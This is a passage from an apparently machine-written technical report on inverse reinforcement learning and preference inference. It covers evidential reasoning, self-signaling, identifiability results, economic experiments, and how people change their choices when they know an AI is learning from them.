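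Hardly anyone would believe in such a dislike, because it would be a strange coincidence if it followed the predictor's accuracy so exactly. But this is a judgment about what people are likely to want, so it is a normative assumption. Simplicity doesn't clearly support it, since both descriptions contain the same short formula, one as part of how the person reasons and the other as part of what they want. No test rules out the reversed pair either, in which the person dislikes money and always takes the act that evidential reasoning ranks lowest.

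Evidence about how someone reached a decision could help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls instead of folding against Bob, who has been playing confidently. If Alice wants money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, she has judged from his manner that he probably holds the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, and calling fits both. An observer could tell which one is Alice's from the steps of her calculation, but only if they knew which quantities in it stand for the cards and which for Bob's manner. With a one-boxer, the observer would have to find out whether the person's estimate of what is in the box changes with the act they are considering.

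Watching someone learn may also reveal their preferences. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested observing a small child choose between a cupcake and a cricket many times. If the child comes to pick the cupcake reliably, the child probably prefers it. This assumes that practice brings choices closer to wants, which is plausible for cupcakes. This method is less useful for Newcomb's problem, where repeated play could teach people to one-box without any evidential reasoning.

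### What a fixed behavioral model can reveal

Most IRL programs avoid the general theorem by fixing the behavioral model in advance, but several unknowns remain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists deal with them. For a problem with 10 states and two acts, Rawat and Rust count 10 independent numbers in the policy, but 211 in the rewards, the person's beliefs about what follows each act and the discount factor combined. To reduce the number of unknowns, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, this assumption doesn't settle whether to specify the transition function causally or estimate it from other people's outcomes.

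If the learner also knows the transition function and the discount factor γ, the remaining ambiguity has an exact description. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the gym has a potential of 10, while everywhere else has 0. The new reward function adds 9 for entering the gym and subtracts 10 for leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of entering, that loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two changes cancel. Changes cancel in a similar way along every path, so all plans from the same starting point gain or lose the same amount.

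Skalse and Abate prove that the behavior of a Boltzmann-rational person determines the reward function up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the action's average reward. The same holds for people who maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness. Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the system acts in the environment where it learned. Optimal choices reveal less, because they show which actions are best in each state but usually not how the other policies compare.

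The ambiguity matters as soon as the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example where the learner sets the reward for each act to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For someone who one-boxes 95% of the time, the reward is −0.05 for one-boxing and −3.00 for two-boxing. This reward function always fits perfectly. If the person really does maximize reward plus a bonus for randomness, it differs from the true one only by the harmless changes. But it only describes how the person acts in one environment. If a coin toss replaced the predictor, it would still give a higher reward to leaving the sure box behind.

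Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one act in every state, called an anchor. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor is wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but the inferred rewards are wrong and its predictions for new situations may be too. Self-signaling makes this mistake easy. Abstaining brings good news to the smoker in Prelec's example, but it is easy to anchor its value at 0 because nothing seems to happen. This is why the learner in that example got the sign of the cigarette's value wrong.

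Data from several environments can replace an anchor. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments with sufficiently different transition functions are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the behavioral model is correct. Comparing choices made when a predictor fills the opaque box with choices made when a coin toss decides its contents also wouldn't help a learner that assumes people reason causally. The act doesn't influence the box in either case, so the learner would treat the two as the same environment.

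### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate also ask, roughly, when a learner with the wrong behavioral model is still certain to infer a reward function equivalent to the true one. Provided the model works when there is no error, they prove that this happens if and only if the person always behaves as the model would predict for some reward function equivalent to their own.

What the condition requires depends on what counts as equivalent. If the learner only needs to find the best behavior, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only people who try every act and take the best acts most often. If the learner must rank all policies correctly, the model tolerates no error except a wrong β, which may depend on what the person wants but can't vary between states. A learner that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error by either standard.

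Skalse and Abate leave environments where someone predicts a person's acts to future work, so this report applies their conditions to evidential reasoning and self-signaling. It assumes that each decision is a single choice between two acts, that β = 1, and that $1,000 has a value of 1. For the smokers, good news is worth 2, and the cigarette is worth 1 to a quitter and 3 to a lifer.

| Person | Better act by its effects | How often the model predicts that act | How often the person chooses it |
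|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential reasoner, 60% predictor, $3,000 prize | Two-boxing | 73% | 60% |
| Evidential reasoner, 90% predictor, $1,000,000 prize | Two-boxing | 73% | Almost never |
| Self-signaling lifer | Smoking | 95% | 73% |
| Self-signaling quitter | Smoking | 73% | 27% |

The evidential reasoner with the $3,000 prize and the lifer still choose the better act most often, so the learner can infer what is best for them in these situations, although it underestimates how much they care. The other two people choose the worse act most often, so the learner wrongly infers that this act is better for them.

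The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a way of choosing only if it works for every reward function a person might have. It therefore doesn't tolerate evidential reasoning when the act is any evidence about something it doesn't cause. Even a 60% predictor will lead an evidential reasoner to one-box if the prize is large enough. Nor does the model tolerate self-signaling when good news can be worth more than the difference in outcome utility between the acts. A designer who knew that the news was always worth less than this difference could still use the model to find the best behavior, but not to rank all policies correctly, because the same person would seem to have one β when deciding whether to smoke and another when choosing between two brands of tea.

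The result for self-signaling also depends on what belongs in the reward function. If the pleasure of good news counts as part of what the person wants, the quitter has chosen the best act and the behavioral model is correct. But the reward for abstaining then changes with what the person already believes about herself, so a reward function learned from a smoker who is unsure whether she is a quitter would be wrong once she was sure.

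### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

A learner with a nearly correct behavioral model can still infer a reward with the wrong sign. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 50.1% of the time. For an evidential reasoner, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.501 after one-boxing and 0.499 after two-boxing. A learner that assumes causal reasoning might use 0.5 for both, an error of only 0.001. But evidential reasoning favors one-boxing by 0.002 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $1,000, while causal reasoning favors two-boxing by the same amount. If the evidential reasoner's reward is 0.001 per dollar, they one-box 73% of the time, and the learner infers a reward of −0.001 per dollar.

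The error is so large because the $1,000,000 cancels out of the causal comparison and the learner has to explain the choice with the $1,000 alone.

Skalse and Abate also worked out how far a slightly wrong transition function can throw off the inferred reward function. Their scale for the distance between reward functions runs from 0, for two that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for exact opposites. If the learner's transition function is wrong at all, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be less than 0.5 from the true one. A wrong discount factor has the same effect in any environment where acts make a difference.

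Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in observed behavior, such as those from watching someone for a limited time. With such errors, no continuous behavioral model, in which small changes in reward produce small changes in behavior, can guarantee a distance of less than 1. This result is less worrying because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. Someone with a reward of 0.000001 per dollar who reasons causally two-boxes about 50.03% of the time, and someone with the opposite reward does so about 49.98% of the time. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such faint preferences are probably rare. The example of the 50.1% predictor doesn't depend on them, only on a large prize.

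All these theorems concern the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioral models caused large errors, but better models reduced those errors. Improving a behavioral model is therefore worthwhile even though it can't guarantee a good result.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a learner with the wrong behavioral model still arrives at a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own. The calculation can therefore finish without any sign of error. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies partial identifiability to an agent's model of the world as well as its rewards, and examines which acts remain possible given that uncertainty. This is closer to the one-boxer's case, where the observer is unsure what the person thinks the act indicates.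 *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behavior alone is not enough and proposes training on tasks where the rewards are already known.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that remains even when people choose perfectly. It appears when every act that is best for one goal is also best for another. If one-boxing is the only best act both for someone who wants money and for someone who wants to avoid the sure box, a learner that starts by giving each goal a 50% probability will stay at 50% however often it sees the person one-box. Making the person more reliable doesn't help, because they would one-box more consistently under either goal.

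Rawat and Rust point to work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and others showing that a learner can sometimes predict behavior in a new situation without knowing the reward function. Both descriptions of the one-boxer, for example, imply that the person will leave the sure box again if another 90% predictor offers the same sums. But they differ on what the person will do if a coin toss decides whether the other box is filled, and on whether a system that collects the extra $1,000 for the person has helped them.

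## Separating how people reason from what they want

Choices in a single situation can fit several combinations of wants and ways of reasoning, but a researcher who can change the situation can gather more evidence. Suppose three people like money and face the boxes that Naito and Shirado used, with $1 in the sure box and either $3 or nothing in the other. The predictor is right 90% of the time. The causal reasoner takes both boxes, and the evidential reasoner takes one. The self-signaler reasons causally about the money but also takes one box, because taking the dollar would be a sign to them that they are greedy, and avoiding that sign is worth more than $1 to them.

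### Five changes to the experiment

The table shows what each person should do if the researcher changes one thing. These predictions follow from the definitions in earlier sections. Only the second row has much direct experimental evidence.

| Change | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner | Self-signaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor's accuracy drops to 60% | Both boxes | Switches to both boxes | One box |
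| The person learns the forecast before choosing | Both boxes | Switches to both boxes | One box |
| After the forecast, a coin toss assigns the person one box or both | More pleased with both boxes | More pleased with both boxes | More pleased with both boxes |
| All winnings go to charity, so taking the dollar isn't greedy | Both boxes | One box | Switches to both boxes |
| The person will soon forget the choice | Both boxes | One box | Switches to both boxes if only their later self-image matters to them |

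Varying the accuracy of the predictions gives the most precise test of evidential reasoning, because evidential reasoners should switch from two boxes to one at a known accuracy. That threshold is 0.5 plus the sure sum divided by twice the prize, which is two-thirds here. A researcher whose program forecasts both choices with 80% accuracy could lower the accuracy by replacing some forecasts with coin tosses and telling participants how many. Replacing 40% of them leaves an accuracy of 68%, and replacing half leaves 65%. An evidential reasoner who makes no mistakes will take one box at 68% and both at 65%.

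Someone who switches at a different accuracy may have a second motive. An evidential reasoner with a dislike of taking the sure box worth 40 cents will switch at 60% accuracy. If the prize rises to $10, the same dislike will make them switch at 53%, so trying a second prize tests whether the dislike is constant. This test can't rule out the kind of dislike described earlier, which varies exactly with the predictor's accuracy.

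*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, by Laidlaw and Russell, analyzes a similar threshold. Its example is a doctor who treats a patient for a heart attack whenever the probability of one is high enough. The doctor's threshold shows how they weigh needless treatment against a missed heart attack, but obvious cases reveal nothing about it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can locate the threshold from uncertain cases, and needs fewer observations when more of the cases fall near it. They don't discuss predictors, but the same logic suggests running most trials at accuracies close to two-thirds, because someone who one-boxes with a 90% predictor has shown only that their threshold is below 90%.

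The self-signaler might respond to accuracy in the opposite direction. With a 90% predictor, even a greedy evidential reasoner would leave the dollar, so leaving it is weak evidence of a generous character. A greedy reasoner has no reason to leave the dollar with a 50% predictor, so leaving it then is stronger evidence of generosity.

If a coin toss assigns the boxes, all three people should prefer to get both, because the assignment is no evidence about the forecast or about anyone's character. This test shows a preference they share but doesn't separate them. It also relies on how pleased people say they are, and a self-signaler may not want to admit caring about a dollar. To make people forget each choice, the researcher could have them make hundreds quickly and show them only their total winnings. A self-signaler who enjoys the good news at the moment of choosing would still leave the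 dollar, as the evidential reasoner would, so the charity version is the better test of that motive.

### Evidence from the prisoner's dilemma

The evidence for the second row comes from games in which another player's move takes the place of the forecast. In Shafir and Tversky's prisoner's dilemma experiment, 37% of players cooperated when they didn't know the other's move. Only about 15% cooperated after learning that the other had cooperated, and almost none did after learning that the other had competed. Daley and Sadowski (2017) point out in *Magical thinking* that players who wish to return kindness should instead be most willing to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated. A self-signaler who cooperates to feel kind would also have no reason to stop after learning the other's move. The result may depend on the setting, since Clark and Sefton (2001) found some evidence that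 it can reverse when people play repeatedly.

Two other findings that Daley and Sadowski cite help narrow down the motive. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found that people chose more selfishly when the other player had no move to make, although an altruist would have had as much reason to be generous. Morris and colleagues (1998) found that people cooperated more when they moved first than when they moved second, even though the second player didn't know what the first had done. Evidential reasoning doesn't explain this difference, because a person's own choice is equally good evidence about a similar person's hidden move whether that move is in the past or the future. Someone who believes their choice influences the other player's could cooperate more when moving first, if they accept that nothing can influence a move already made. A researcher could run the same comparison in Newcomb's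 problem by having the predictor make its forecast after the choice, without seeing it.

### Measuring the belief that others will act alike

Daley and Sadowski call this belief in influence magical thinking, and their model measures its strength. A player gives probability α to the other player making the same choice as they do, whichever it is, and probability 1 − α to the other choosing independently. Suppose each player gets $15 if both cooperate and $5 if both compete, and that competing always pays g dollars more than cooperating against the same move. The player cooperates if

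α × $10 > (1 − α) × g

A player who switches to competing once g passes $2.50 must have an α of 0.2.

In most games, the gain from competing depends on the other's move. Let it be x against someone who cooperates and y against someone who competes, and let P be the probability that an independent player competes. The rule is then

α × $10 > (1 − α) × (P × y + (1 − P) × x)

Suppose the same player is also indifferent when x is $4 and y is $1. Then P must be 0.5. P is the same in every game where this player is indifferent, because in the model everyone with a lower α competes in those games and everyone with a higher α cooperates. Choices across games therefore reveal both how strongly the player believes in their own influence and how often they expect others to compete.

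Daley and Sadowski prove that this works in general. They show that the model can explain a group's choices if and only if the choices meet five conditions, and that each player's α is then unique. One condition is that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding the same sum to each, changes nobody's choice. Another is that someone willing to compete will still do so when competing becomes more profitable. Experiments support both. For example, Charness and colleagues (2016) saw cooperation fall from 60% to 23% as the gains from competing rose. Experimenters have paid little attention to a third condition, that players who compete more readily must also respond more to the gain from exploiting a cooperator.

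The uniqueness result is compatible with the theorem that any preferences can fit any behavior, because the model assumes that players want the payoffs. Once preferences are fixed, choices can reveal beliefs. A learner that doesn't know what players want must also consider that they might get a warm glow from cooperating. In the example, a warm glow worth $2.50 explains the switch at $2.50 just as well as an α of 0.2.

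Doubling every payoff would separate the two explanations. If g is $2, both predict cooperation. Doubling raises g to $4, more than the $2.50 glow, so the person with the glow competes. The magical thinker still cooperates, because mutual cooperation now pays $20 more than mutual competition. In laboratory games, scaling the payoffs seems to have little effect on cooperation, which is evidence against a fixed glow. A glow that grew with the stakes would fit this evidence, but Daley and Sadowski find it hard to see why the glow would depend on the reward for mutual cooperation and not on what the player gave up to cooperate.

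The choices in these games can't distinguish a magical thinker from an evidential reasoner, as Daley and Sadowski acknowledge, because both follow the same formula. A learner therefore can't infer from an α of 0.2 alone whether someone has a false belief.

### Estimating a Kantian motive

People may also cooperate because they follow the rule they would want everyone to follow, like the Kantian voters discussed earlier. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) estimated the strength of this motive in the laboratory. Its model gives a weight κ to what a player would earn if the other player used the same strategy, and 1 − κ to what the player actually expects to earn. It also allows people to dislike earning less or more than the other player.

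At Tilburg University, 136 people played 18 two-person versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. Each person chose what to do in both roles and said what they thought others would do. The researchers paid them for their choices in one randomly selected game and for the accuracy of their beliefs in another. Average earnings were €18.80. The statistical model treats each person as Boltzmann-rational, with their own level of randomness.

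A trust game shows how such data can reveal κ. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or invest. If the first player invests, the second can give back, so that both get R points, or keep the money, which leaves the investor with 10 and the keeper with 90. Someone who is certain that the other player would keep the money, and who cares only about actual payoffs, should ignore R when deciding whether to invest, because they never expect to receive it as the investor. A Kantian with the same belief who would give back as the second player does take R into account. Leaving aside any dislike of being behind, they invest if κ is at least 1/3 when R is 50, or at least 1/5 when R is 70.

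A learner that omits κ will wrongly infer that the Kantian cares about inequality. Suppose R is 70, and a player with a κ of 0.4 invests as first player and doesn't mind being ahead. Each role is equally likely, so giving back lowers their average by 10 points, which counts as a loss of 6 after weighting. If everyone who invests also gave back, the player would average 70 points instead of 50, which counts as a gain of 8. The gain is larger, so they give back. Without κ, the learner has to explain this choice by inferring that the player loses at least a quarter of a point of utility for each point they are ahead.

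In van Leeuwen and Alger's data, the estimate of how people reason depends on an assumption about what they want. The paper reports most results for the 112 people whose estimates weren't extreme. Treating them as one typical person gives a κ of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01. Dividing them into two types fits much better. About 62% dislike being either ahead or behind, and the other 38% dislike only being behind, but κ is 0.10 for both. These figures assume that people value every extra point equally. If value is instead logarithmic, so that each extra point matters less as the total grows, the typical κ doubles to 0.20 and the dislike of being ahead disappears.

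Adding κ improved the fit to the observed choices but barely helped to predict new ones. When van Leeuwen and Alger predicted choices in each game from those in the others, individual models with attitudes to inequality got 55.2% right, and adding κ raised this to 55.5%. Models of pure self-interest got 48.8%. Adding κ helped some of the versions with risk aversion more. A standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters selected a model with κ for only 21 of the 112 people.

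It is also unclear whether κ measures Kantian morality. Van Leeuwen and Alger argue that magical thinking would affect the beliefs that participants reported, so κ should measure something else. But participants reported only one belief for each decision, whereas a magical thinker or evidential reasoner has a different belief for each act they might choose. Apart from the attitudes to inequality, Van Leeuwen and Alger's formula is the same as Daley and Sadowski's with κ in place of α. A κ of 0.10 could therefore also mean that people think there is a 10% chance that the other player will do whatever they do. Researchers could check by asking participants what others would do if they themselves cooperated, and again if they competed.

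### Learning how people choose

The economic models use a short list of motives chosen in advance by the researchers. IRL researchers first took a similar approach. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote a program that takes a person's path through a small town and computes the probability of each of many combinations of what the person wants, what they believe, how they discount the future and how randomly they choose.

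In one test, a person went to a donut store twice and once took a long detour around it to a vegetarian cafe. A program that assumed constant preferences would infer that the person liked donuts and treat the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' program put the probability at 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe but sometimes gave in to temptation. Of 50 human judges, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak support. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the program because it considers only three types of planner (one that doesn't discount the future, a naive hyperbolic discounter and a sophisticated one) and limited ranges for everything else.

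To model evidential reasoning, the program would need one more type of person, for whom the probability that the box is full depends on the act. The earlier calculation with four hypotheses about a one-boxer is a small example of this. Self-signaling would be harder to add, because the program would also have to infer the trait, the person's self-image and the value of good news. In either case, the program could identify only motives that someone had included in it.

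Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without such a list. As their behavioral model, they trained a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. One algorithm trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then holds it fixed and adjusts the rewards in 1,000 other tasks until the network's policy matches the observed behavior. The other algorithm, which has no known rewards, first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

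Both algorithms assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. To escape the impossibility theorem, the first also relies on the known rewards, and the second on people being close to optimal. Shah and colleagues tested them on 12 kinds of simulated walker, including hyperbolic discounters and overconfident planners. A system that acted on the inferred rewards earned this much of the maximum, on average:

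| What the learner does | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learns the behavioral model from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Starts from a perfect planner and adjusts | 86.4% |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 79.7% |
| Assumes perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Learns both parts with no starting point | 2.6% |

All five learners used a neural network, which only approximates planning. For walkers who were perfect planners, replacing the network with a nearly exact calculation raised the share from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from this approximation was larger than the gain from learning the biases.

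The assumption that people are nearly optimal is especially hard to apply to Newcomb's problem, because someone has to decide what counts as optimal. If the network starts as a perfect causal planner, a one-boxer appears to dislike money, and the program may revise its estimate of the person's rewards before it revises its model of their reasoning. If the network starts as an evidential planner, it may misread two-boxers. The version with known rewards avoids this problem, but Shah told the interviewer Daniel Filan that it was unrealistic in practice.

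*Supervised Reward Inference* also uses known rewards but does not use a behavioral model. One network compresses examples of a person's behavior into a list of numbers, and a second uses those numbers to predict the reward in any state. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behavior, weighted by their probabilities. This holds only if the people observed later behave like those in the training data.

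The tests used scripted behavior in simulations. In one, a robot arm reached toward the place where it should put an object but didn't pick anything up. A system trained on the inferred rewards closed about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. The method also matched or beat Shah and colleagues' first algorithm with every kind of simulated walker. It did worst when the labeled states left out places that the system later explored.

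### Trying these methods on one-boxers and self-signalers

None of these three papers tests its method on evidential or self-signaling choices. To test a method on one-boxers, a researcher would need to already know what they want. Filan suggests paying in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one to anyone who maximizes expected utility, however much they like money.

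Participants must also want different things, or the learner would have nothing to infer. A researcher could privately tell half of them that each blue token earns them a ticket, and the other half that each token takes one away. The sure box holds 10 tokens. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has put 30 tokens in the opaque box if it predicted that the participant would take only that box, and none otherwise. Among people who want tokens, evidential reasoners take one box and causal reasoners take both. Among people who want to avoid tokens, causal reasoners take one box and evidential reasoners take both, because an evidential reasoner expects 27 tokens from taking one box and only 13 from taking both.

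If 40% of each half reason evidentially, then 40% of those who want tokens take one box, and so do 60% of those who want to avoid them. Given only this choice, a learner should put the probability that a one-boxer wants tokens at 0.4. That is the best possible estimate on average, but it favors the wrong preference for every evidential reasoner who wants tokens. A second choice, with a coin toss in place of the predictor, would solve the problem, since everyone who wants tokens would then take both boxes. This assumes that participants are thinking about the tickets and not about what the learner will infer.

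Self-signaling is harder to study this way because hardly anyone thinks better of themselves for collecting assigned rewards such as blue tokens. A learner trained on such choices would have no examples of people giving something up for good news about themselves, so it would probably infer that a smoker who refuses a cigarette doesn't want it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so their first assumption is a strong one.

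The training tasks could instead combine known payoffs with a trait that people care about. The researcher could give tickets for each answer, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec paid cents for classifying Korean characters, and tell a random half of the participants that certain answers are a sign of intelligence. Both halves would get the same tickets, so the difference in their answers would measure how much people favor answers that suggest they're intelligent. But what someone gives up to feel intelligent for a few minutes may be a poor guide to what a smoker gives up to believe that she'll quit. To learn about the smoker, the researcher would need to study choices that affect that belief, and in those choices nobody can assign the value of the cigarette.

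## When people know a system is learning from their choices

Paid raters know that a company will train an AI system on their answers, and many other people suspect that an app is modeling their clicks. Knowing or suspecting this can give people new reasons to choose one option over another. Most of the methods described so far assume instead that people choose as if nobody were learning from them.

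In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose someone would accept $2 if only the money and the insult mattered, but rejects it in a study that will train an AI. They may be teaching, because a rejection now could lead the AI to make better offers later. They may want to look good to whoever reads the data. Or they may be self-signaling, rejecting the offer to avoid seeing themselves as easy to push around.

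Teaching and looking good are causal motives, since the answer changes what the AI does or what a reader thinks. Self-signaling isn't, because the answer doesn't change the trait it signals. People who are teaching the system answer according to what they want it to do, people who want to look good answer according to what they think the reader admires, and self-signalers answer according to what they admire in themselves. Any of these motives can lead someone to reject an offer in the ultimatum game, so a researcher has to change the situation to tell them apart.

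| What the person knows | Teaching | Looking good | Self-signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI will learn from the answer, and researchers will read it | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Researchers will read the answer, but no AI will learn from it | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| An AI will learn from the answer, but nobody can trace it to the person | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The last column assumes that accepting a low offer is a bad sign whether or not an AI is learning. But a self-signaler who wants to feel that they set a good example might accept one when no AI is learning, just as a teacher would. A researcher could then try to tell the two apart by varying how much one answer affects the AI. A smaller effect gives the teacher less reason to reject a low offer, but may not weaken the self-signaler's reason.

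*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes people who change their behavior or visible characteristics, honestly or not, to get a better result from an AI decision system.

### Training an AI to make fair offers

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. Participants received offers from other people or from an AI, and some knew that their responses would train an AI to make offers. These participants rejected more unfair offers than the others did, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

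*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments. In the first, 217 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. About half learned that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did (p = 0.01), but did not reject higher offers more often. The second experiment recruited 339 people and added a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group.

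Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little in these experiments. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up 5 cents on average. The later session paid 15%, so a participant who came back to face the AI would have recovered more than that if its average offer had risen by 34 cents. Self-interest could therefore explain the rejections in the first experiment, but not those by people who were training an AI for others.

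An IRL program that ignored the training would infer that people in the training groups dislike unfairness more than people in the control group, even though the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. This mistake does little harm if the system only makes offers, because the people training it wanted it to make fair ones. But a system that responded to offers on their behalf would turn down money they would have taken.

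The change also outlasted the training. When Treiman and colleagues invited participants to play again, they said that no AI would learn from the responses this time. Those who had trained an AI before kept rejecting unfair offers more often, which the researchers attribute to habit. Self-signaling could have the same effect, since someone who has just turned down unfair offers on principle may not want to find out that the principle was only for show. Either way, a designer can't get undistorted data from people by telling them the training is over, and would do better to observe them before they hear about any training or to use different people.

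### Were they really teaching?

According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. Kool suggested that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Participants in the 2023 paper may also have wanted to look good. Only the training groups saw a picture of a webcam, which reminded them that an AI was learning but may also have made them feel watched. This motive may be weaker when only a machine is watching, since Treiman and colleagues note that people cheat more on a coin-tossing task when they report to a machine than to a person.

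A follow-up makes calculated, self-interested teaching a less likely explanation. In three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers rather than make them. Some would later make offers to this AI themselves. Accepting unfair offers would earn these participants more immediately, and more later because the AI would learn to accept unfair offers from them. But participants still rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

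Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied how much each person's choices affected an AI algorithm. People chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with someone else. The algorithm, trained on these choices, then made a 31st, which determined half of both players' pay. People chose more selfishly when the algorithm also learned from one other person, or from 99 others, than when it learned from them alone. When it learned from them alone, they were about as generous whether it decided for their own pair or a different one, so the chance to influence their own future pay doesn't explain the difference.

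Concern for others doesn't explain it well either. A person who shared the training with one other had roughly half as much influence, but over two pairs of players instead of one. Someone who wanted to teach the algorithm generosity for other people's sake therefore had about as much reason to do so as a sole trainer. Similarly, an altruistic voter can have good reason to vote despite the small chance of deciding an election, because the result affects many people. Klockmann and colleagues think that sharing the training gave people an excuse to be selfish, an interpretation they repeat in *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025). An excuse makes a selfish choice less revealing about the person who makes it, so this explanation fits both self-signaling and wanting to look good to others.

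The evidence is mixed on how people train an AI that will affect others. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) found that people who knew their training would affect later participants' pay were more generous, but only if the algorithm might also harm them personally. In the ultimatum game, however, people trained an AI to be fair even when only others would face it. The results may differ because rejecting an unfair offer also punishes whoever made it.

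### The person as a teacher

Some IRL methods assume that people will teach the system. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to show it. Ordinary IRL is the robot's best strategy in this game if the person acts as though the robot weren't there.

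In their example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items but gains them 4.1 on the robot's.

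A teacher should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone who ignores the robot should do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary chooser will therefore conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, when it might be 0.46. The opposite mistake can be worse. If the robot mistakes an ordinary chooser with a θ of 0.49 for a teacher and sees them make two staples, it will rule out every value above 0.45, including the true one, and no later evidence can reverse that.

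Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two errors in general. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to learn whether it may go on the grass. If the grass is off limits, everyone uses the pavement. If it's allowed, an ordinary walker uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. If the robot starts with even odds and sees someone use the pavement, the chance that the grass is allowed is 1/3 if the person is an ordinary walker and 0 if they are a teacher. A robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary walker therefore infers too little from the choice, and one that makes the opposite mistake infers too much.

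Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a robot share a payoff, mistaking an ordinary chooser for a teacher is at least as bad as mistaking a teacher for an ordinary chooser. A robot that assumes ordinary choice does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary chooser, because the teacher is trying to help it. When the person is an ordinary chooser, the robot's assumption is correct, so it does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching.

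Milli and Dragan also tested both assumptions, ordinary choice and teaching, on the paths of 60 people through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some of these people knew that another person would learn from their path. Even for them, the robot that assumed ordinary choice inferred the rewards slightly more accurately, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of them fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. Making the teaching model more realistic didn't help the robot that used it. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people's choices better can still make the inferred rewards less accurate.

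A designer who doesn't know whether people are teaching should therefore assume that they aren't. But the proof holds only if teaching helps, or at least doesn't harm, a robot that assumes ordinary choice. It doesn't cover people who choose in order to look good or feel good about themselves, because their choices can mislead the robot.

### A kind answer and a blunt one

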